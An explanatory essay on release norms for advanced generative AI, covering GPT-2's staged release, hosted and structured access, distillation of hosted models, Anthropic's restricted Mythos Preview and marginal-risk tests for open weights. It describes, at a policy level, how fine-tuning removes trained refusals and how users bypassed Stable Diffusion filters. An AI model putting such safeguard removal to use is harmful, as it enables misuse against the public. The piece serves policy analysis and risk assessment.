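# Release norms for advanced generative AI: the Western debate and its neglect of authoritarian states

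## What it means to release a model

Release norms for generative AI are shared expectations about when, to whom and in what form a developer makes a model available. People have debated them since 2019, when the American company OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages. Most of the debate has been in the United States and Europe, and in 2023 Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers objected that it had largely overlooked people in autocracies, states whose citizens cannot remove their rulers in free elections. To judge the norms or the objection, readers need some knowledge of what a developer hands over and what it gives up when it releases a model.

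### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model's output comes close to the examples in the training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, an American site where developers post models for download.

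Training an advanced model takes a great deal of money and hardware, but the result is a file of weights that can be copied. Anyone who has the weights and computers with enough memory to load them can run the model without the training data or the developer's permission.

They can also change it by fine-tuning, which is further training that alters how the model behaves and needs far less data and computing power than the original training. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and a law firm might use it to teach a model its house style. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, which are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that a provider uses to block them. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, as when the developer has trained the model to decline requests for malware. Others run separately from the model on the provider's computers,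 such as filters on requests and answers or a cap on how much one account can generate.

If a model's weights get out, its trained refusals go with them, but the filters and caps do not. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that malicious users can remove those refusals by fine-tuning, and that even training on harmless data can weaken them by accident. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model that never leaves the provider's machines, and this too can override its safeguards.

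Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced the framework jointly. It notes that a developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. If someone spends a night trying to get a working virus out of such a model, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer has a chance to notice and close the account. If researchers find a flaw, the developer can fix it for every user by repairing one copy. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, the developer can switch it off.

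After a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

That asymmetry is an argument for caution, but not a decisive one, because the time lost while a useful model is withheld can't be recovered either. Tse and colleagues set out the benefits of openness before the risks. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model. Organisations with sensitive records can run the model on their own premises, and people who speak languages that commercial providers neglect can adapt it to their needs.

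A model has open weights if anyone may download its weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", although most come without the data and the training process, so outsiders can run and modify them but cannot rebuild them.

### Six levels of release

The choice between "open" and "closed" is therefore too coarse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) sorts the generative systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels by how their developers first released them.

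At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the system. The public knew that Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, existed but could not test it. Outsiders depend on the samples the company chooses to show, and Solaiman points out that companies can choose flattering ones, such as pictures of animals and human silhouettes but no faces.

Staged release comes next, and GPT-2 is the standard example. OpenAI released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, and used the time between releases to study possible harms with outside partners.

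At the next two levels, the public can use a model but never holds a copy of it. Midjourney, an image generator, offered what Solaiman calls hosted access, in which people typed a request into a website or the chat service Discord and got a picture back. OpenAI released GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model directly. Outsiders can use an API to build products on a model and test it far more thoroughly than they could by typing requests by hand, while the provider can still track users and limit the volume of requests. In both cases the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and the term "hosted access" in its wider sense covers both.

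A developer that makes a model downloadable gives users a copy of its weights. Solaiman's example is Meta's language model OPT-175B. The developer can still approve applicants one by one, but an approved applicant can pass the file to someone else, and the developer may never learn of it. In a fully open release, the developer publishes everything, including data, code and documentation. More than a thousand researchers in the BigScience project built the language model BLOOM this way.

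For arguments about who can misuse a model, the step from API to download matters more than any other on this scale, because the developer then loses its means of controlling how the model is used. Staged release fits the scale less well because it describes a sequence over time more than a single position, and a model can move across most of the scale within two weeks. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them twelve days after the hosted release.

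Moonshot deliberately took the same route in 2026, and at the same speed. On 23 October it opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its apps and API, and on its Kimi site it promised the weights by 4 November. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot knew it would lose control of the model within days, so it built in one safeguard beforehand by removing hacking material from the training data, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

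Solaiman found in the 2023 data that developers tended to publish language models with fewer than six billion parameters and to keep the more powerful ones closed, especially at large companies. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters is now open to download, so size is no longer a good guide to how a developer will release a model.

### Release and access

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, meaning whether a developer makes a model or its parts available, from access, meaning whether people can use them in practice. It divides access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing covers hardware and money. Technical usability covers the interfaces and skills people need to use the model. Utility is whether the model is useful to a particular user, which can depend on whether it handles the user's language.

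Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, does badly on the first axis. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running it locally takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips if the model is compressed, and twelve at full precision with the longest inputs. At about $25,000 a chip, the chips cost $200,000 to $300,000, not including servers.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is much bigger. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese technology site ITHome, 问舟 (2026) puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, and notes the gap between "downloadable" and "can be run locally". An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so even the compressed version would fill eighteen of them. At the same price, those would cost about $450,000, and they would have almost no memory left for running the model.

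ChatGPT is the opposite case. OpenAI keeps the model weights, but anyone with a browser can use a free version in countries where OpenAI offers the service. By early December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) made this point by asking an audience of AI researchers and policy people who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one. Far fewer had hosted one. Easy access can also help people do harm. Solaiman's example was the attacker who blew up a Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working on the plan with ChatGPT.

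The contrast is less sharp than these two cases suggest. People who cannot afford the chips can rent them by the hour or pay another company that hosts the open model. In early 2025, Llama cost less per word from such companies than GPT-4 did from OpenAI. Developers also make small models by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Small distilled versions of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, run on a personal computer, though they are weaker than the original.

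The distinction affects who gains from a release. A bill of a few hundred thousand dollars would stop a student but not a government ministry. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that the risk of misuse from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because only they can run and fine-tune them. Providers of hosted access can also refuse whole countries by blocking their internet addresses. Solaiman and colleagues note that this may prevent misuse from those places but also shuts out everyone there who would have benefited.

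### Norms, policies, commitments and laws

People in this debate use "norm" for several different things, including company policies, voluntary commitments and laws. A company's decision not to release its weights is a policy, which it can drop next quarter. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, so breaking it is at least somewhat embarrassing. A law is a rule that the state enforces with penalties.

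A norm is a practice that others expect developers to follow. If one developer gives security teams access to a new model a month before releasing it to the public, that is a policy. It becomes a norm once customers, researchers and rival companies start asking why another developer did not do the same. A legislature may or may not later write the norm into law.

Much of what exists today falls between policy and commitment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count twelve companies that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025. Each company writes its own framework, describing how it plans to manage risks as it builds more capable models. Bengio and colleagues add that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

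Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence, and BLOOM's licence sets conditions on how people may use the model. A court could in principle enforce such terms, but a developer that cannot see what people do with a downloaded model will rarely know that someone has broken them. In practice, the terms may therefore work more like norms than laws.

Strictly speaking, there are few settled release norms. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that no standards body existed to form a consensus on responsible release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI in the European Union, the United States, China, Britain and international forums, still found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Most of the "norms" in the literature are therefore proposals, which some developers sometimes follow.

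### Whose debate it is

"The Western debate" means the argument among developers, governments and researchers in the United States, Europe and allied countries. The label made good sense in 2023, when Solaiman observed that most large AI companies were in Western countries while people used their systems worldwide.

The label "Western" fits the debate less well now. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and Chinese authors, including Tse and colleagues, write about how to do so safely. Tse and colleagues held workshops in Paris and Shanghai, and Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology commented on their framework. Casper and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI both belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel includes nominees of China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Authoritarian states are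 therefore represented in the debate, at least as governments and as homes of AI companies, but this doesn't establish that anyone in it speaks for the people those states govern.

Which release norms can their supporters defend, given what has happened when developers tried them? And how does the answer change once it also accounts for people living under autocracies?

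## Staged release and hosted access

Staged release and hosted access, two of the oldest proposed norms, let a developer keep control of its model after launch. A developer can stage a release by publishing smaller versions of the model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or by giving a few people access before opening it to more.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced reasonable passages about half the time. Researchers normally published such models, but OpenAI withheld the full version, the training data and the training code, and released only a much smaller model.

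OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains why the company delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and automate spam and phishing. It knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2, but hoped a delay would limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It admitted that it was not sure this was the right decision.

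In February OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. The plan to release larger and larger versions came in May.

| Release | Parameters | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a version too weak to do much harm |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Many groups could already train something as good, and the risk was well below that of the full model |
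| 20 August 2019 | 774 million | Monitoring had turned up useful applications and no malicious ones |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the August version's |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so both sets of figures appear in accounts of the case.

According to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company weighed risks and benefits between releases, watched for misuse, and talked to other developers, including more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also partnered with four outside research institutions, which could study the full model before its public release.

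One of the four, Cornell University, tested how convincing the text was. OpenAI reported in August that in one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a real propagandist would. Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of each version's text out of ten. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. That argument is reasonable, but the same scores also show that most of the measured gain in credibility was already public by August.

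Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that extremists could use it to generate propaganda for each. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that this was too low for the detector to work alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written and a detector classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

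OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could not see what people did with the versions they had downloaded. The absence of known misuse could mean either that the delay helped or that the model was never very dangerous. GPT-2 did not bring the widespread misuse OpenAI had feared even after the full release, which favours the second explanation.

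### Who followed OpenAI's example

For staged release to become a norm, other developers had to adopt it, and several did. In May 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) reported that people rated Grover's disinformation as more trustworthy than disinformation written by humans, and that the best generators were also the best detectors. The researchers published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it.

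Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, explained the decision in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. OpenAI's experiment had partly inspired the decision, but Zellers mostly argued for openness. The largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could build something bigger, while people working on defences needed the weights. Zellers also found the vetting unsatisfactory. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and the team had made up the rules itself, so the next group to build such a model might well choose different ones.

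The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, on the grounds that the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 were the same size. Hugging Face built a chatbot on GPT-2 and decided not to release the large version.

Connor Leahy, a student, nearly ended the experiment early. He used free computing from Google, about 200 hours of work and 600 to 800 euros to train what he believed was a copy of the full GPT-2. He announced that he would publish it on 1 July and asked readers to talk him out of it. OpenAI staff spent an hour with him but did not change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, then persuaded him not to publish. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online discussion of the episode, quotes Leahy's reasons. He still stood by most of his case for release, but he thought that someone would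 one day build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern.

Little was lost through his restraint. In an *Addendum*, Leahy published scores for GPT-2 and his copy on three tests of text prediction, where lower is better. On one of them GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released.

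In August two master's students did what Leahy had decided against and put their own 1.5-billion-parameter replica online, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no previous experience in language modelling, and that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy. The new norm had therefore kept a model of that size off the internet for about six months. Several research groups accepted the norm, but two people who disagreed with it and had access to enough computing power could get round it.

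### What the critics said

Much of the academic reaction was hostile from the start. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that many language researchers thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for media attention.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had more specific complaints. OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before academics, and headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. It had also published a list of possible harms without a proper risk assessment, which nobody outside the company could do either. EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. Convincing fake text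 has no manufacturer who can fix it, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publishing. The partnerships OpenAI announced in May partly addressed the complaint about academics.

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, went further in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing, and argued that restricting access is the only protection against the destructive kind. Deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop, so Zhang thought hiding them was a mistake and would have accepted at most a short delay with a fixed end date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued the opposite, on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied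 so much on social media for the truth.

The Photoshop argument doesn't carry over well to later models. Public awareness may protect people against a forged article, but it doesn't protect a hospital whose software has a security flaw. The objection that others can replicate a withheld model has held up better. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, who had rebuilt GPT-2, said that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that the staged release had achieved little in this case because the work was so easy to repeat, but that it might set a useful precedent.

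Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended it on similar grounds. He said that if the field was going to build much more powerful systems, it would need precedents for handling high-stakes research, and somebody had to set the first ones. *GPT-2 five years later* (Simon Willison, 2024) noted that a model of GPT-2's class by then cost about $20 to train. It linked to a retrospective essay in which Clark compared the decision to a financial trade, where you can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

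### Norms proposed after GPT-2

OpenAI had made its decision alone, and most of the proposals that followed would have given others a say in such decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Rebecca Crootof (2019) listed questions for developers to consider before publishing, including who might be harmed, how badly and how soon, whether the harm could be reversed, and what the world would lose if the research stayed private. She also warned that a company can exaggerate a danger to justify withholding something for commercial reasons, a problem she called pretext and one that would come up again in 2026. She proposed that developers describe what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can judge whether the reason is believable.

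The Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies and research groups, began hosting discussions about GPT-2 within weeks of its announcement. These discussions led to the organization's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which makes six recommendations. It recommends that researchers report more in their papers, including the likely consequences of the work and the computing power it used, and make discussion of consequences normal. It also recommends that research leaders review those consequences earlier and praise people who spot bad ones, and that conferences and journals consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

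These practices are sensible for a university department but have less influence on a company that launches a product without submitting it to any journal. The Partnership on AI left common rules for product launches to future work and warned that its recommendations might create a false sense of security.

Two proposals dealt more directly with the release decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model, because if developers choose their own auditors, an auditor who publishes something unflattering may not get the next model. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, then called for a review board to develop shared norms for foundation models, meaning large models such as GPT-3 that people adapt to many uses. By "release" they meant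 giving outside researchers access to data, code and models, which is narrower than launching a product. They worried about too little access for researchers as well as the dangerous uses that had concerned OpenAI in 2019, and wanted more coordination on both.

Neither board could have forced a developer to do anything. In his thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which has a chapter on staged release, Toby Shevlane concluded that the existing scientific field is an insecure foundation for new systems of governance. The case of GPT-2 supports this conclusion. A norm of waiting conflicts with researchers' strong reasons to publish and share.

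### Structured access

Holding back the larger versions of GPT-2 was also a crude way to prevent harm, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) sees a general problem with sharing a technology as information, which is that any information that lets people use it for good also lets them misuse it.

Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't get any text from the model as published, but anyone who found substitute code online could use it without restriction, offensive answers included.

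Structured access avoids this by letting people use a model without holding a copy. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens some rooms of a building. The developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version, either of which would let them escape the use controls. Some of these controls can in principle work on a user's own computer, for example through encrypted weights that require a key, but Shevlane thinks a hosted service is much better suited to them.

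Before letting a developer build on a hosted model, the provider can check who is applying and ask what the product is for. It can also require a login and give more trusted customers more access. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 in this way, it treated some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, as generally safe. It banned spam and judged social media posts case by case. It would probably have approved a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but it was keen to keep developers from building one that would talk about anything.

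Once the start-up has access, the provider can monitor its requests and may notice that the mathematics tutor has begun to write political posts. It can also set a rate limit, which slows down anyone who wants harmful text in bulk. It can ban a start-up that breaks the rules, or withdraw a single dangerous ability from everyone. OpenAI had none of these powers over GPT-2, so Shevlane does not count that release as structured access.

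Shevlane considers the concentration of power the most serious drawback of this arrangement. A company decides what everyone else may do with a general-purpose tool that it also has an interest in selling. Shevlane's first answer is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. The second is that open release spreads power less than people assume. It lets each user do as they like with the technology, but gives them no say in how others use it. Many tools also help those who already have authority. Even if everyone can buy handcuffs, the police still make the arrests, and employees can't put their boss under AI surveillance. Shevlane adds that a provider could refuse access to governments that want AI for political repression, which is impossible after an open release.

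The handcuffs comparison works well for surveillance software but less well for a language model, which a student or a small newspaper can use without having authority over anyone. The first answer depends on rules that did not exist in most places when Shevlane wrote. Without them, a provider that refuses repressive governments does so voluntarily and can reverse the decision.

Hosted access also makes outside scrutiny harder, because researchers without the weights can see a model's answers but can't examine how it arrives at them. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send their analysis tools to the developer, which would run them and return the results, or that approved researchers could get deeper access if they promise not to share anything that would help someone copy the model. Both would help, but the company under study would still decide who studies it, which is the problem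 the staged release board was meant to solve. Smaller developers may also be unable to afford a hosted service. For them, Shevlane suggests a shared platform that would hold many developers' models and apply one set of access rules.

### Copying a model through the gate

The main technical limit on hosted access is distillation, in which a copier trains its own model on the hosted model's answers and doesn't need the weights. The copier uses the service as a paying customer would, and the answers it collects are the product the service sells.

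Shevlane foresaw this in 2022, calling it "model stealing", and proposed quotas on the number of requests. A quota for each account works against someone with one account but does much less against an organisation that can open many under different names. A provider that lowers the quota for everyone will drive away customers with large but honest needs. Identity checks help because they make each extra account more expensive to get.

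In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. The accusation comes from a competitor, and the best evidence for it would be Anthropic's records of who asked Claude what. Outsiders can't inspect those records, so this dispute, too, is hard to check independently. But if Anthropic is even roughly right, access controls that stop an individual from misusing a model may not stop a well-funded company from reproducing some of its capabilities.

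The consequences are greater when the copier publishes its own weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do. Anthropic can ban an account, but it can't remove an ability from someone else's model. Its filters and monitoring don't cover the new model either, and whether that model refuses dangerous requests depends on how its maker trained it.

Distillation differs from theft of the weights because the copier still needs computers, engineers and a capable model of its own to train. The copier also can't begin without access, so a developer that first serves only a small group of known customers delays both copying and misuse. Hosted access to a frontier model therefore works partly through delay, as staged release does.

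### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic combined the two norms in April 2026 with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability it described as a leap beyond that of earlier models. It kept the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so that they could use it to secure their software.

Anthropic's plan for Mythos Preview answers some of the objections to GPT-2's staged release. EFF had complained that nobody could repair the problem during the delay. Software makers can fix their products, so the comparison with responsible disclosure fits Mythos Preview much better than it fitted fake news. Anthropic also staged the release by user, which let defenders work with the strong model, whereas most researchers in 2019 had to study weaker versions of GPT-2. The value of this head start depends on how fast defenders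 can make repairs and how soon attackers get a comparable model.

Other objections still apply. Anthropic chose the participants itself, as OpenAI had chosen its partners, without a neutral board. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises it, so Crootof's pretext problem is more serious for a company with a product to sell.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws (turning a known mistake in a program into a working attack), with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

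The ability to exploit flaws is the main reason to keep a model like Mythos Preview from attackers, and that part of Anthropic's case held up. Working attacks also help defenders decide which flaws to fix first. But defenders benefit most from finding unknown flaws, and the evidence that the model improved this was weaker. The review therefore supports restricting Mythos Preview more firmly than it supports the hope that the organisations selected for Glasswing would get a great deal done in the meantime. The seven months are also a rough guide to the length of the lead. If other developers kept to the trend, they would reach the same level towards the end of 2026.

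Anthropic widened access sooner than that, launching Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. In Shevlane's terms, this is a use control that works on each request. Anthropic, which in April had asked who the user was, now also had to judge what the user wanted. This lets far more people benefit from the model, but intent is harder to judge, because a programmer testing her own company's website and a criminal attacking it may type much the same thing. If the filter is too strict, honest security workers get the weaker model, and if it's too loose, April's restrictions lose much of their purpose. A hosted provider can at least adjust the filter after launch.

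Two months passed between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, compared with nine between the first and last versions of GPT-2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also began with a limited preview, so more than one company now follows the practice. There is still no agreed length for the restricted period or agreed test that a developer must pass before ending it.

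## Open weights and the test of added risk

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't adjust its safeguards afterwards the way Anthropic can with Fable 5, so it has to judge the risk correctly before release. People disagree about how to do this, especially about what to compare the new model with.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed counting only marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. Most of the paper's 25 authors came from universities, but some worked at Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which have an interest in open models. The paper is still a good starting point because it covers both the weak and the strong points of the case for openness.

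### The case for publishing weights

Much AI safety research depends on altering parts of a model and seeing what changes, which requires its weights. Companies regularly retire closed models, but researchers who have a model's weights can repeat an experiment years later. Some studies, including one that simulated how people behave online, abuse included, need a model without safety filters. But to find out where a model's biases come from, researchers also need the training data.

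A simpler argument for open weights is privacy. A hospital can train an open model on patient records without moving them off its own machines, but it might be unwilling or legally unable to send them to an outside service.

Local control also affects who decides what a model may say. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model sets those limits for everyone, and that people increasingly get information through such models. With open weights, a newspaper or a language community can set its own limits. A government censor can do the same, which makes this premise harder to assess than the one about privacy.

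Supporters also expect more competition. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which would have cost about $6 million at the rental prices of February 2024. A start-up that downloads them saves that money. If different companies adapt their models in different ways, one flaw is less likely to affect them all. But the markets for chips and computing remain highly concentrated, and a developer that can't see how people use its model finds it harder to improve. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the economic benefits are largely undocumented. *Beyond the Binary* cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, but the number of projects is weak evidence of their economic value.

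### The case against

The main premise of the case against open weights is that nobody can undo a release, even one meant for a limited group. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights soon leaked. Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain, but by then Meta couldn't get the copies back.

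Users can also remove the safeguards. Stability AI built filters against sexual images into Stable Diffusion, but users of the published version quickly bypassed them and made pornographic images, some resembling real people who had not consented. Language models' safeguards are no harder to remove. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities remained intact.

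The developer of an open model also cannot monitor its use, although a company that hosts open models for others could watch for misuse on its own machines. Closed models are an imperfect standard for comparison because users sometimes get past their refusals with prompts or fine-tuning, so an open release removes a protection that was already incomplete.

The remaining premise deserves more attention. After a model's release, other people keep training it and building tools around it, which can give it abilities that nobody tested for. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how large such gains can be. Kimi describes it as Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, with much more training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to Constantin. No test of K3 in July could have measured what that extra training would add. Few outsiders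 could afford as much training as Moonshot did, so the example is better evidence of what a state or a large company could do with published weights than of what a lone criminal could do.

### Six steps for measuring what a release adds

Even if all these premises are true, a particular release may not do harm. If an open model explains how a virus spreads and an encyclopedia explains it equally well, the model adds no risk. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask anyone who warns about a kind of misuse to work through six steps, which they adapted from computer security. They scored seven published studies on these steps, each about a different kind of misuse. The right-hand column of the table shows their scores for Micah Musser's 2023 study of disinformation.

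| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Musser's study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Complete |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm happens without open models | Partial: examples, but no measure of their effect on society |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm, and how well | Missing: mentions defences without judging them |
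| Marginal risk | What open models add to all this | Missing: shows cheaper writing, but not that more people are misled |
| New defences | How easily defenders could adapt | Partial: covers monitoring by AI companies, but not what social media platforms could do |
| Assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Complete |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete, the exception being one on child sexual abuse material. A study warning that open models could give people access to pandemic viruses, for example, did not compare the models with what anyone could find online. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models have made things worse.

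They also applied the test to two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people. Open image models let people with no skill do what used to take some practice with Photoshop, many of the models run on a phone or laptop, and victims had already come forward. They found little marginal risk for software that looks for security flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model this way. The second answer depended on two stated assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions were reasonable in February 2024 but look much less safe now.

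### The test applied to disinformation

Musser's study left gaps, so this section applies the whole test to one case. Suppose a government office with money and a few dozen staff tries to sway voters in another country through fake social media accounts. This choice of threat affects the answer, because a lone activist with the same aim would have different problems.

Influence operations existed long before language models. Chinese and Russian agencies have paid people to write posts in bulk. Researchers can count the posts, but the count doesn't show how many minds they changed, so the existing risk is hard to quantify.

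Platforms defend themselves partly by looking at behaviour. They search for accounts that act together and use puzzles to keep out automated sign-ups. These defences don't depend on who or what wrote the text, so a better text generator does little to defeat them.

An open model would make the office's writing cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues think that distribution, which includes maintaining accounts and avoiding moderators, probably costs such operations far more than writing does. If, for illustration, the office spends $1 million a year, including $200,000 on writing, a model that does three quarters of the writing saves $150,000, or 15% of the budget. The office could get some of that saving from a hosted model by opening accounts under false names, so the open model adds only the difference in cost and trouble between the two.

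Defenders can respond by getting better at spotting networks of accounts. Detecting the text itself is less promising, because detectors like the one OpenAI built for GPT-2 raise too many false alarms. However, researchers can use open models to build and test detectors.

An open model adds a little risk in the hands of this office and would add more in the hands of a small group with no money for writers. Both estimates assume that distribution stays expensive. AI agents that can set up accounts and hold conversations by themselves would weaken that assumption, so someone should redo the estimates regularly.

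They also assume that the platform wants to keep the propagandist out. A government addressing its own population may own the platform or be able to give it orders, in which case distribution is easy and the defences in the third step hardly exist. None of the seven studies examined that case.

### When small steps add up

The most serious objection to the marginal risk test is that risk can accumulate when developers use it repeatedly. Each new model looks only slightly more dangerous than the last, so each passes. After enough releases, the public has a very dangerous model, although nobody ever approved a large increase in risk. Wallace and colleagues, whose own study relied heavily on such comparisons, gave this warning and said developers should also look at absolute risk.

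In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (CAISI, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, which are closed.

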